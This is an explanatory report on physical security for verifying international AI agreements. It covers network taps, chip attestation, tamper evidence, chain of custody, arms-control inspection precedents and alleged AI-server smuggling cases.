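# Physical security for AI hardware verification, and the limits of physical unclonable functions

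## What hardware verification needs from physical security

Hardware verification means using devices and measurements to check what AI chips compute, without taking their owner's word for it. Most proposals are meant for international agreements. Suppose two rival states agree that neither will train an AI model beyond a certain size until outsiders have tested it. One of them runs a data centre with a hundred thousand AI chips and says it spent last month using them to answer customers' questions. The other state wants evidence, but it cannot send people to read the disks, because they hold trained models, customer data and code that the owner has good reason to keep secret, especially from a rival.

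*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a RAND working paper, uses two terms from computer security. The prover is the party that owns the chips and makes claims about them, and the verifier is the party that checks those claims without trusting the prover. The prover may be a company, but the hard case is a company backed by its government. According to the paper, the verifier has to find out whether the chips did the declared work, whether they did anything else, and whether the prover has undeclared data centres. Guards and inspectors at a known site help only with what happens there. Finding a hidden data centre requires other methods, such as tracking chips from the factory onwards, satellite images and intelligence work.

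### Hashes and signatures

Nearly every scheme uses two tools from cryptography. The first is a hash, a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from data of any size. The same data always give the same hash, changing one character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash. A prover that gives the verifier the hash of a file has therefore committed to that file, because it cannot later pass off a different file as the original. Until the prover shows the file, the verifier learns practically nothing about the contents from the hash, provided that it cannot guess them.

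A digital signature uses a pair of numbers: a signing key, which stays secret inside a device, and a public key, which anyone can use to check what the device has signed. A valid signature shows that whoever made it was able to use the signing key, and that the message has not changed since it was signed.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes putting network taps, which copy the traffic passing through a cable, on every information-carrying cable between a data centre and the outside world. The taps hash the traffic and send the verifier only the hashes, while the prover stores the traffic itself. Weeks later, the verifier picks some hashes at random. The prover must then feed the matching data into a secured computing facility, where machines repeat the computation and compare the results without showing the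 data to the verifier. A prover who has deleted or altered the data cannot supply data that match the hashes. No one has yet demonstrated the design in hardware, and its designers expect a demonstration to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months.

### Features inside the chip and devices outside it

Off-chip schemes use separate devices, such as network taps, to observe the AI chips. On-chip schemes rely on security features that the manufacturer builds into the AI chips. These include secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved system software, and confidential computing, which runs a program in a protected area that even the machine's owner cannot read. With features like these, a chip can produce an attestation, a signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. It can also sign certificates stating which code and data went into a model.

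On-chip schemes offer the most direct view of the work because the chip has access to everything it computes, but they depend on the chip being secure and trustworthy. Baker and colleagues call the track record of such features mixed at best. A graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's certified security module in 2020, and Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities that researchers found in 2024 in its and AMD's technologies of this kind. Manufacturers usually cannot repair a hardware flaw after production, and replacing four million of Nvidia's H100 AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. In an agreement between the United States and China, at least one side would also have to rely on chips whose designers and factories it has no reason to trust.

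Off-chip devices avoid much of this. Engineers can add them to existing data centres, keep them simple, and buy the parts from suppliers chosen for security. They are less precise, because the verifier has to infer from outside what the chips are doing, and narrow error margins might require one device per chip, or millions in total. Some off-chip schemes use analogue sensors, such as power meters, instead of taps or alongside them. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper bound on the amount of covert computing that is consistent with a given power record, but leaves open how tightly such measurements can limit computing that an operator is trying to hide.

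The FlexHEG (flexible hardware-enabled guarantee) design falls somewhere between the two families. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes connecting an AI chip to a small "guarantee processor" that checks claims about the chip's use, and housing both in a protective enclosure.

### Three questions about a device

All of these schemes draw their evidence from physical objects, and the objects stand in a building that the prover controls. Before the verifier can believe a hash or a certificate, it needs answers to three questions about the object that produced it:

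- Is this the right device?
- Has anyone altered it?
- Do its cables run where the prover has declared?

A counterfeit tap could send hashes of invented traffic. A genuine AI chip whose secure boot someone has disabled could sign false certificates. A genuine, unaltered tap on the wrong cable would accurately record irrelevant traffic. Cryptography helps verify a device's identity, since the device can sign a fresh message with a key that only it should hold. It helps somewhat with detecting alteration, but it can't show whether a device is connected to the right cable.

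Suppose a server hall has one fibre to the outside world with a genuine tap on it, and the prover adds a second, untapped fibre to carry undeclared work. The tap correctly hashes all the declared work, which still leaves by the first fibre. When the verifier challenges a thousand hashes, the prover produces a thousand matching records, and every repeated computation agrees. The verifier would receive exactly the same hashes from an honest hall with the same declared work and no second fibre. Cryptographic checks are computations on the messages the verifier receives, so they cannot tell the two halls apart, even with a longer key or a better hash function. Someone has to inspect the cables to find the second fibre.

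Cankaya and colleagues acknowledge that their architecture depends on the tap being the only channel out of the facility, which means no data can leave by radio or through power lines. They leave to others the physical monitoring needed to ensure this.

One apparent way around the problem is to put the checking device so close to the AI chip that all traffic must pass through it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes such a device, called an interlock. It sits inside the chip's enclosure, forms the only path for data and instructions into the chip, and can encrypt outgoing data. Verifiers then need to check the wiring only inside the enclosure, rather than throughout the building. They must still establish that the interlock is the only path and that nobody has opened the enclosure.

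The other way is to look for signs of undeclared work. If chips spend part of their time on an undeclared job, the declared jobs will seem unnecessarily slow, or the chips will draw more power than those jobs need. Baker and colleagues build one of their verification layers on this kind of accounting, and it could expose a second fibre that no tap would detect. But the power meter also has to be genuine, unaltered and attached to the right cable.

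### The covert adversary

How strong the physical protection must be depends on what the prover is willing to risk. A covert adversary will cheat, but only if it is unlikely to be caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Aumann and Lindell, 2010) places this adversary between two older assumptions in cryptography: the "semi-honest" party, who follows the rules but tries to learn more than it should, and the "malicious" party, who will do anything. Protocols that protect against malicious parties are inefficient, and Aumann and Lindell argue that much of business, politics and diplomacy doesn't need them.

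Aumann and Lindell's definition has one adjustable number, the deterrence factor ε, which is greater than 0 and at most 1. Honest parties detect an attempt to cheat with probability at least ε, though the cheating may still succeed. In their basic protocol, one party prepares two copies of a scrambled circuit and the other opens one at random to check it, which gives ε = 1/2. Ten copies raise it to 9/10. Opening a few randomly chosen devices in a data centre follows the same logic.

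Naci Cankaya, lead author of the fingerprinting paper and a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, carries the idea over to treaties in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026). In that paper's version, deterrence works when

probability of detection × cost of being caught > expected gain from cheating.

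To deter a cheat that has an even chance of being detected, the penalty must be more than twice what the cheat hopes to gain. If the chance of detection is nine in ten, a penalty slightly larger than the gain is enough. Even certain detection will not deter a state that expects a secret training run to bring it a lasting strategic lead if its rivals cannot impose a penalty as large as the value of that lead.

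A defender has an advantage over an attacker who must stay covert, because that attacker has to avoid detection on every attempt, while an openly hostile one can keep trying. Several imperfect checks may therefore add up to a strong deterrent. Cankaya names two things that weaken this advantage. First, an attacker can rehearse in secret on a replica of the equipment and use only the methods that work reliably. Second, physical evidence is ambiguous. Aumann and Lindell require that a protocol accuse a party only if that party cheated, but a mismatched hash may come from fraud, a cosmic ray that flipped a bit, or faulty software, so a cheating prover can blame a malfunction. For this reason, Cankaya wants the parties to study typical false alarms before deployment and agree in advance on how to conduct an investigation.

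### Tamper-evident, tamper-resistant, tamper-responsive

A tamper-evident device is built so that interference leaves a trace an inspector can find. A tamper-resistant device is built so that interference takes time, skill or costly tools, but successful interference may leave no trace. A tamper-responsive device detects interference as it happens and reacts, for example by erasing its keys or disabling the chip, which requires sensors and usually a battery. "Tamper-proof", a term common in policy proposals, is best read as a goal.

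Petrie and Aarne consider a tamper-evident enclosure sufficient for verifying what chips have done, because a covert adversary could not open large numbers of enclosures unnoticed. Guarantees about what chips will do in future need a tamper-responsive enclosure. A state that has decided to abandon an agreement no longer minds leaving traces, and only a device that disables itself would stop it from using the chips.

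*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that tamper evidence helps to detect violators but does not by itself prevent tampering, and that it needs to be backed by enforcement. It also needs inspectors, because seals don't deter tampering if nobody checks them.

### Guarding the site and distrusting the silicon

Cankaya's overview assumes a worst case in which the prover and the verifier are each a government acting together with all its domestic companies, and the verifier would like to use its checks to steal the prover's models. Against such opponents, access control, guarding and inspection are prerequisites. They must ensure that people install and wire the devices correctly, but they need not include deep inspection of silicon. Seals, signing keys and physical unclonable functions (PUFs), which use random manufacturing variation as a fingerprint,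 can add extra layers of protection, but the system never relies on them as the only defence against counterfeits and tampering. Cankaya doubts that anyone will soon, if ever, be able to give full assurance against tampering by a highly capable adversary whose abilities are unknown.

The overview sorts the contents of a data centre by the attention they need. Guards, cameras and sensors continuously monitor:

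- who enters and leaves the data centre, and which devices they handle while inside;
- whether the prover's servers give off suspicious amounts of radio or sound, using sensors that the verifier installs and that send it nothing except an alarm;
- the cabling of the taps and of the verifier's other sensors;
- the perimeter outside the facility.

Inspectors occasionally check random samples of:

- all the analogue components on which security depends, including those that control where data can flow;
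- the verifier's analogue sensors for guarding the air gaps, which both parties test to see that they behave as specified;
- the origin of devices, meaning whether the prover, the verifier or someone else made them;
- any anti-tamper seals.

Two things stay untrusted even after inspection:

- any semiconductor device that processes information, unless the party relying on it had it fabricated and assembled at home;
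- any software that is neither open to formal verification (mathematical proof that it does what its specification requires) nor written at home by the party relying on it.

The lists cover the three questions unevenly. They call for constant monitoring of wiring, and for spot checks of identity on top of constant monitoring of who touches what. The overview largely abandons trying to establish that nobody has altered the chips. Researchers have shown that a factory can hide a hardware Trojan, a malicious change in a chip, by altering only the distribution of the impurities that make silicon conduct. Such a change adds no components, leaves the layout the same, and is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. According to Cankaya, nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and succeeded only with extremely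 minimal chips.

The system therefore lets each side trust only its own chips and has the two sides check each other. The verifier's tap sends its hashes down an optical fibre. A splitter, in its simplest form two glass fibres fused together, gives the prover an identical copy of the light. The prover recomputes the hashes from its own record of the traffic to check that the tap has sent nothing else. Both sides have to trust the splitter, but it contains no logic that could hide anything, and an inspector can examine it under a microscope. If that is not enough, Cankaya suggests making such parts easy to replace, so that inspectors can remove one without warning and take it apart in a laboratory.

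This arrangement makes alteration of the chips matter less and the identity of the tap matter more. The verifier trusts the tap because it made it, and that trust is justified only while the box in the rack is the one it delivered. If the prover switched the tap off, the verifier would notice the missing hashes. To cheat, the prover would have to replace the tap with something that produces plausible hashes able to stand up to later challenges, and do so in a building where others watch who goes near the rack.

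The prover may also worry that the guards and inspectors might be spies. Cankaya suggests teams of people from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Baker and colleagues point to nuclear inspections, where representatives of the inspected state have accompanied the inspectors at all times.

### Designs that rely on secured chips or enclosures

Other researchers rely more on the hardware. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025), a conference talk, proposes extending the attestation that processors and network chips can already perform to a whole data centre. Tamper-evident cameras and verifiable access controls would cover the physical side. Cankaya's system needs many of the same cameras, but it assumes that the prover's chips may be compromised. Aarne's proposal uses the chips' signed statements as the main evidence about what ran on them, so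 a flaw in the chips' security would undermine the core of the scheme.

FlexHEG depends on the security of the guarantee processor and the enclosure around it. Petrie and Aarne concede that state attackers can probably defeat the best enclosures now available, at a cost per device that is hard to estimate. A method that takes weeks of laboratory work per chip is useless to a prover who needs ten thousand chips, but a cheap method would defeat the design. Petrie and Aarne estimate that FlexHEG parts built into new AI chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from when a manufacturer starts work to displace older hardware at the frontier of AI development. Versions retrofitted to existing chips would arrive sooner, though an attacker might find them easier to detach. Cankaya wants a system that states can deploy within weeks or months, for less than a tenth of the cost of the hardware it monitors.

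The two approaches overlap. Petrie and Aarne say that an enclosure could surround one chip, a rack of them or, at the extreme, an entire data centre, and a guarded building is roughly the last case. A larger boundary is quicker to set up because it does not have to fit a particular chip, but it has more surface to defend, and a single breach exposes everything inside.

A boundary of that size needs people to watch it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of verification methods, classes physical inspection as deployable today, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. It also cites an assessment that the most demanding AI audits, which combine short-notice visits, destructive testing of hardware samples and continuous monitoring for deception, are not yet feasible. Cankaya's lists include most of these measures, but limit destructive testing to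 simple optical parts.

The overview is a working draft. Cankaya presents its assumptions about physical security as assertions based on research experience and conversations with security experts, and invites readers to correct them. Cankaya also calls the section on threats under-developed. The overview describes a system already in operation and leaves out its secure setup, which is when a prover could most easily lay a second fibre. It also leaves open how to install the taps securely, how to power them, and what kind of alarm line could withstand a hostile state.

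## Controlling who and what enters the site

Even perfect guarding that began on opening day would leave in place a second fibre that the prover laid during construction, or a tap that it swapped in the delivery van. Someone therefore has to watch the building and the hardware before then and record what they see.

### From the factory to the scrap heap

Chain of custody is the unbroken record of who held a device and where it was. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* bases its plan for locating AI chips on such a record. Governments would first locate the chips, either by checking declarations with physical inspections or by monitoring chip factories, and would then keep them under observation. The paper favours tracking chips over searching for secret data centres because few factories make the chips, and because distributed training, which spreads one training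 run over several sites, lets many small data centres do the work of a large one.

The verifier's own devices need a record for a different reason. The verifier tracks AI chips mostly to know that none have left and no extra ones have arrived, but it tracks a tap it built itself to make sure nobody has substituted another. The prover worries that the tap might contain a transmitter or something worse. If the prover takes the tap away to examine it, the verifier can no longer be sure what comes back. For radiation detectors, arms-control laboratories have studied solving this problem by delivering more units than the site needs. The prover randomly chooses which units to put into service and which to take away and dismantle, and the dismantled ones never return.

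A complete record would cover seven stages:

| Stage | What to record | Who should be present | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | Identity of every unit, including rejects | Verifier's monitors at the chip factory; the verifier's own staff where it makes its taps | Unrecorded production; good chips written off as rejects |
| Shipping | Every handover, storage place and delay | Both sides at packing and unpacking | Substitution in a warehouse or lorry |
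| Construction | Photographs of ducts and conduits before builders cover them | Both sides while floors and walls are open | A hidden cable route |
| Installation | Rack position and connections of each device | Both sides | A genuine device in the wrong place |
| Repair | What the technician opened, why and for how long | Prover's technician and verifier's observer | Alteration under cover of maintenance |
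| Replacement | Identities of the old and new units | Both sides | An unapproved unit enters as a spare |
| Disposal | Destruction of each unit | Both sides | "Scrapped" chips go to work elsewhere |

Construction is the stage that inspectors most often cannot monitor. Many of the data centres that an early agreement would cover already exist, and no foreign observer was there to check under the floors before they were closed. Inspectors have to compensate by surveying the finished building.

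Repairs give a dishonest prover an ordinary reason to handle the hardware for as long as the site runs. While training its Llama 3 model on a cluster of 16,384 AI chips, Meta counted 148 interruptions from faulty chips in 54 days. At that rate, a hall with 100,000 chips would have about 17 such faults a day. Not every fault means a new chip, but technicians would be opening racks daily. Unless the verifier sees discarded chips destroyed, a prover can also write off a few thousand working chips a year as broken and use them to build a second, undeclared cluster.

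Paperwork cannot make up for a gap in custody. For example, if a tap spends one night in a room that only the prover can unlock, the verifier can either replace it or identify and inspect it from scratch.

### The Supermicro servers

A prosecution in New York shows how much a record can differ from the hardware it describes. In March 2026 the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun in *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The indictment does not name the American server manufacturer, but Supermicro has acknowledged that the case concerns two of its employees and a contractor. Neither the company nor its customer in the case is a defendant.

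Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025 while posing as their final user. They say it then had the servers repacked in unmarked boxes and sent on to China, which US export rules forbid without a licence. Servers worth at least $510 million were allegedly shipped this way in a few weeks of April and May 2025.

The manufacturer's compliance staff did check, but according to the Department of Justice, the defendants staged thousands of "dummy" servers, non-working physical replicas, where the customer was supposedly storing its purchases. An audit in August 2025 covered a warehouse full of them. Some of the same dummies allegedly appeared again when the US Department of Commerce came to inspect. Before that visit, prosecutors say, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to remove and attach labels and serial-number stickers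 on the boxes and dummies. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment, dates the Commerce visit to December 2025. It also describes allegations that Chang arranged a "friendly" auditor, worked with the customer's executives to manage access during audits, and helped produce false leases so that the customer would seem to have enough data-centre space.

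An auditor who only counts boxes and reads serial numbers on labels cannot rule out that every real server is in another country, because labels can be moved to replicas. To identify a server, an inspector needs something that cannot be peeled off, such as a signature made with a key inside the machine or a physical feature that is hard to copy. Even switching on a few servers of the inspector's choosing would have exposed non-working replicas. Servers in a warehouse draw no power and do no work, so an observer has less to check than with running servers in a rack, and a verifier has reason to be more suspicious of stored spares.

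In the New York case, the alleged fakes carried real-looking labels so that they would count as present, but false labels can also hide real chips. *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of Texas, describes a separate smuggling case from December 2025 in which workers in American warehouses allegedly replaced the Nvidia labels on genuine chips with the name of an invented company so that nobody would notice the chips leaving.

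Visiting the site is not enough either. Taiwanese prosecutors charged eight people in August 2026 over another set of servers. Nvidia and Supermicro had sent staff to look at the intended server hall in September 2025. According to UDN's court report *涉轉賣高階伺服器案…法院昨開庭 被告否認犯罪、檢控隱匿*, prosecutors accuse a manager at Nvidia's Taiwan branch of concealing both that the rented area could not hold the 130 servers ordered and that the buyer was passing off a price quotation as its lease. A project manager at the company that owned the hall, also a defendant, denies any crime.

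The New York case is only partly resolved. Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls, to smuggle, to defraud the United States and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang had not appeared in court by then (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). The court had set Liaw's trial for 2 November and Sun's sentencing for September 2027 (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*). In mid-November, Mint's *What to know about Super Micro Computer as Singapore probes alleged diversion* still described the allegations as not established in court. Sun's plea does not prove the charges against Liaw and Chang, who are presumed innocent.

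### Perimeters and gates

The best-known precedent for foreign inspectors monitoring the gate of a sensitive site is the Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk, east of Moscow. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned the SS-20 missile but allowed the larger SS-25, whose first stage looked much like the SS-20's. Votkinsk had assembled both, so from July 1988 American inspectors lived beside the plant and checked what came out. Soviet inspectors did the same at a rocket-motor plant in Magna, Utah. START, the strategic arms treaty that entered into force in December 1994, continued the monitoring at Votkinsk until the treaty expired in December 2009, and also provided for monitoring at Pavlograd in Ukraine and Promontory in Utah.

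Each side could keep up to 30 inspectors at a monitored plant. They watched the perimeter and a portal through which all large cargo had to leave. They measured the vehicles and were interested only in those big enough to carry a missile limited by the treaty. Under the 1987 treaty, the Americans could also X-ray departing missile canisters and have eight a year opened. In March 1990, during a dispute over how to operate the X-ray machine, the Soviets moved missiles out over the inspectors' objections. Monitoring the portal let Washington know at once, but the inspectors had no way to stop the train carrying the missiles.

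A missile of this kind is about 20 metres long and weighs tens of tonnes. An eight-chip AI server weighs about 130 kilograms, one of its chips fits in a rucksack, and a tap or a coil of fibre fits in a coat pocket. How much this weakens the analogy depends on what the prover wants to move. Bringing in 10,000 undeclared chips would mean moving 1,250 servers weighing more than 160 tonnes, and a gate with a weighbridge and an X-ray machine would have a good chance of detecting them. The same gate offers little protection against someone replacing a single tap, which may be all the prover needs to do.

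The Votkinsk inspectors monitored what left the site. Guards at a data centre have to monitor both what enters and what leaves, because undeclared chips can be brought in and declared chips can be taken to a hidden site. A data centre's product, unlike a missile, can also leave by cable without passing through a gate.

Verifiers could build the boundary itself using rules borrowed from those that AI companies are beginning to write for their own protection. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for "Security Level 5", which is meant to withstand the top-priority operations of the most capable states. The assumed attacker has the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to a billion dollars. The document is a preliminary draft and covers only measures that need years of preparation, such as buildings and hardware procurement.

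Its physical rules come largely from American standards for rooms that hold classified intelligence. Protected equipment sits in "Red Zones", where the walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, with no windows unless safety codes require them. Sensors cover every entry point and detect motion inside. Guards must respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if sensitive material is out in the open, or within 15 if it is locked in approved containers. Every entrance has a mantrap, a small space between two interlocking doors. It checks each person's credentials and detects whether someone else has slipped in behind them.

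Most of these measures would help a verifier. A room with no gaps has fewer places to hide a cable. A mantrap catches people who tailgate or use borrowed badges, but it does not stop an authorised employee whose employer has told them to cheat. The prover also owns the door controller and its log, so the verifier has to trust the prover for the log's accuracy unless it has its own way of counting people through the door.

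Ordinary practice is less strict. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls* include a rule that only authorised personnel may enter areas with sensitive data. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* finds that current data-centre standards rarely require enough protection against leaking radio and electrical signals, except for classified work. Red Zones require radio shielding and filtered power, which would also help a verifier who is worried about an undeclared transmitter.

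### Cameras

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, runs well over a thousand surveillance cameras in more than thirty countries. A typical camera sits in a sealed housing and points at something that should rarely move, such as a reactor cover or a spent fuel pond. It takes a picture every few minutes or when the view changes. Inspectors review the pictures on their next visit, or the agency receives them over a secure link. The agency also uses seals on containers, so the material can still be monitored if either a camera or a seal fails.

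The agency calls chain of custody "continuity of knowledge", and events in Iran show how the agency can lose it. From February 2021 the cameras at several Iranian sites kept recording, but Iran held on to the recordings. That June, sabotage at a centrifuge workshop in Karaj destroyed one of the agency's four cameras there, and the inspectors never recovered the camera's storage. In June 2022 Iran removed 27 cameras. The agency later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges and could not restore it. This could happen without anyone spoofing a camera because the inspected state controlled the building where the cameras stood and the safe where the recordings were kept.

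Nuclear sites are also easier to monitor with cameras. Moving a cask of spent fuel takes a crane and a good deal of time, so one picture every few minutes will catch it. A technician in a server hall can move a fibre from one socket to another in seconds, with their back to the camera. Monitoring the hall would therefore require continuous video from several angles, and someone or something to review it. The video would show that a person stood at rack 40 for eleven minutes more reliably than it would show what they did there.

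Ownership of the cameras is also a problem, because the verifier would suspect that the prover's cameras were replaying old footage, and the prover would suspect that the verifier's cameras were reading screens. The two sides could build the cameras jointly and each receive the same picture, much as the optical splitter gives both sides the same hashes from a tap. Alternatively, the footage could stay on site while only its hashes leave, so that the prover can't edit it later without detection and the verifier can demand to see particular minutes. The second arrangement protects secrets better but doesn't raise an alarm by itself. In the Supermicro case, for example, surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling that prosecutors allege, but the stills appeared in a press release months after the Commerce inspection.

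### Escorts, guards and logs

Under the draft by Thiergart and colleagues, only people with the highest of five internal clearances may enter a Red Zone unescorted, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Everyone else, including holders of the second-highest clearance and outside vendors, must be escorted continuously by someone with the top clearance, and the operator logs all their activities.

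These rules guard against a lone traitor. Two employees watching each other make it hard for either to act for a foreign power, but both work for the same company, and in a verification agreement the company is the party that might cheat. The company also vets the people it clears, and under the draft its chief security officer or site security manager accredits the facility. A verifier could keep the two-person rule by requiring one person from each side, but accepting the company's own vetting and accreditation would let the prover certify itself.

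The same reasoning applies to guards. A team with guards from both sides can catch a delivery that one side would have let through, and neither side can secretly change the shift record. But guards get bored, become friends, or take bribes, and the host government can expel the foreign guards at any time, although an expulsion is hard to miss.

They are also expensive. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, which is more than four full-time guards before holidays and illness, and pairing the guards doubles that. The 30 inspectors allowed at Votkinsk could have filled the foreign half of each pair at about seven such posts, but that would have left nobody to run the X-ray machine. A data centre with several entrances, a loading dock and daily repairs could quickly use up that many inspectors, which is a good reason to design sites with few entrances.

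Logs of which devices each visitor touched are inexpensive by comparison. If an inspector finds an altered tap, the log helps limit the damage by narrowing the list of people who could have done it and showing which other devices they handled. Inspectors can also cross-check records. The repair order, door record, video and time the device went offline should all agree, and a false entry in one will conflict with the others unless someone has falsified them all. For example, an outage is worth investigating if there is no record of anyone near the rack at the time.

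A log is inadequate if the people it describes also write it, or if it records that a technician opened a rack of forty devices but not which ones they handled. An escort standing next to the technician can record that detail, but needs enough technical skill to recognise the devices. A guard who cannot tell a tap from a power supply can confirm little more than that the visit took place.

### Keeping inspectors from spying

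Everything above puts foreign observers near the prover's most valuable equipment. The security standard for AI companies treats rival states as the main enemy, and under a treaty one of those states would send the inspectors. These inspectors might memorise how the chips connect to one another, photograph a screen or leave a device behind.

The standard answer in arms control is managed access, which lets the host restrict how inspectors see a place as long as they can still answer the question they came to answer. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists the measures permitted during "challenge inspections", its most intrusive visits, which one member can demand of another. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and displays, and log off its computers. It may also insist on random selective access, in which the inspectors choose which rooms to see but may enter only a set share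 of them. The IAEA's Additional Protocol lets a state ask for managed access for reasons that include protecting commercial secrets, provided that the agency can still do what is needed to give credible assurance that the location holds no undeclared nuclear material or activities.

In a server hall, the prover could switch off screens and cover every rack with cloth, and the inspectors would then name the racks they want uncovered. The inspectors could use instruments that never leave the site, so that they take no stored data home. The verifier's permanent equipment would need similar care. Red Zones allow no wireless devices, so a camera that reports to the verifier would need a cable through the shielded wall, and the prover would want to be sure that the cable carries only the agreed signal.

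A cover that hides a trade secret from inspectors could also hide a second fibre. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this problem by requiring a host that gives less than full access to make every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' concern by other means. Nobody knows how well this rule works in a real dispute, because no member requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first twenty-five years.

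The value of an inspection depends largely on who chooses the inspectors and where they look. In the Supermicro indictment, prosecutors allege that the people being audited managed the auditors' access and arranged for a sympathetic auditor. Under random selective access, the host decides what to cover, but the inspectors decide where to look and announce their choice too late for anyone to rearrange the room.

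## Identifying devices by signing keys

After choosing a rack, an inspector still has to check that its chips are the ones on record. Labels can't prove this because they can be peeled off. Nvidia already puts a signing key inside its current data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units, the type of AI chip it makes), so a verifier can check a chip's identity without seeing it.

### From the factory to a signed report

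*Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023), a white paper from Nvidia, describes how the H100 proves its identity. In August 2025 the company updated the paper for its newer Blackwell chips, as *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025). For the H100, the steps are:

1. During manufacture, Nvidia gives each chip its own identity key. It burns the private half into fuses, circuit elements that nobody can reset once they have blown. It keeps the public half and destroys all other copies of the private half.
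2. Nvidia issues a certificate, a signed statement that this public key belongs to a chip the company made.
3. Whenever the chip fully resets, it generates a second key, the attestation key, and certifies it with the identity key. The attestation key does the routine signing.
4. The verifier sends the chip a nonce, a random number of at least 128 bits that it will use only once.
5. The chip measures its firmware, the low-level software that runs it. A measurement here is a hash of code or settings. The chip puts the measurements and the nonce into a report and signs it.
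6. The verifier checks the signature, the nonce and the certificates, and compares the measurements with the reference values that Nvidia publishes for that GPU model and driver version.

The certificates form a chain. Nvidia's root key certifies one or more intermediate keys, which certify the chip's identity key, which certifies the attestation key. A verifier that knows the root key in advance can therefore check any of the company's chips, including one it has never seen.

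The nonce prevents the prover from reusing an old good report after changing the firmware. A random 128-bit nonce has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a prover who had stored a billion old reports would have less than one chance in 10²⁹ of holding one that matched the next challenge. Nvidia's online checking service also stores each nonce for 24 hours and rejects attempts to reuse it for the same device.

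Nvidia's *GPU Claims* lists what the verifier learns at the end, including the status of each certificate, the firmware and driver versions, whether the measurements match, whether secure boot is on, whether debugging functions are enabled, and the chip's model and unique number. One optional entry covers the chip's links to the switches that connect GPUs to one another, but no entry gives the chip's location or describes the network cables leaving the rack.

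Some network equipment can also attest. Nvidia's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* covers several of the company's network cards and a switch chip. A verifier could use attestation to confirm that a network card is genuine and runs approved firmware, but not that its cable is in the right socket.

### What a valid signature proves

If the signature scheme is sound, a valid report proves only that someone who could use the private key signed these measurements after the verifier sent the nonce, not that the rack contains a genuine, unaltered H100.

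A valid signature shows that the expected key signed the verifier's nonce, but not that the chip holding the key is in the rack. A dishonest prover could forward the nonce to a genuine GPU in another building and send back its reply, and the signature would still be valid.

The chip takes its own measurements, so they may also be unreliable if the chip has been altered. They cover code and settings, not the transistors, so a hardware Trojan that left the firmware alone would leave every measurement unchanged. Someone who had altered the measuring circuit could also make it return the expected values. Nertney writes that secure boot and the chip's built-in checks ensure that the GPU always runs firmware signed by Nvidia. Petrie and Aarne more cautiously consider secure boot harder to get around than ordinary software protections, but not completely resistant to an attacker who has physical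 possession of the hardware.

Signatures are also better at showing that chips exist than at showing that there are no others. If 10,000 chips answer with 10,000 different certified keys, the verifier knows that at least 10,000 such keys are in use somewhere. A prover with another 2,000 chips can hide them by never using them to sign anything. To find those, the verifier needs records from the chip factory, guards at the gate, or a power meter.

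When a chip doesn't answer, the reason is unclear. Nvidia's design does not try to stop the operator from cutting the power or disconnecting the network, and Nertney lists such denial of service as out of scope. Chips fail every day in a large hall, so it is normal for some not to answer. An agreement would have to limit how long a declared chip can go without answering before someone inspects it in person.

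### Why keys stop simple counterfeits

The alleged dummies in the Supermicro case carried convincing labels, but they could not have signed a nonce. Copying a real server's certificate would not have helped, because a certificate contains only the public key, and signing requires the private key. Each chip has a different private key, so to pass off a thousand dummies as a thousand different chips, a forger would have to extract a thousand keys or keep a thousand real chips running elsewhere to sign for them.

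Signing keys would also help detect the opposite trick, in which smugglers allegedly put another company's name on genuine Nvidia chips. Anyone who powered up such a chip and challenged it would receive a certificate showing who made it.

An inspector in the hall can deal with the relay problem by unplugging a server from the network and challenging its chips from a portable computer. Nvidia's tools allow such local checks for isolated sites, but Nertney warns that the inspector's copy of the revocation data may be out of date. The inspector also has to be sure that the server has no hidden radio.

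### The maker, the key and the revocation list

All of this depends on trusting the manufacturer. Nvidia creates the identities, signs the firmware, publishes the reference measurements and runs the main checking service. A manufacturer that wanted to cheat, or was compelled to by its government, could certify a key that belonged to no chip, or sign firmware with a hidden function and publish matching reference measurements. In either case, the report would pass the verifier's checks.

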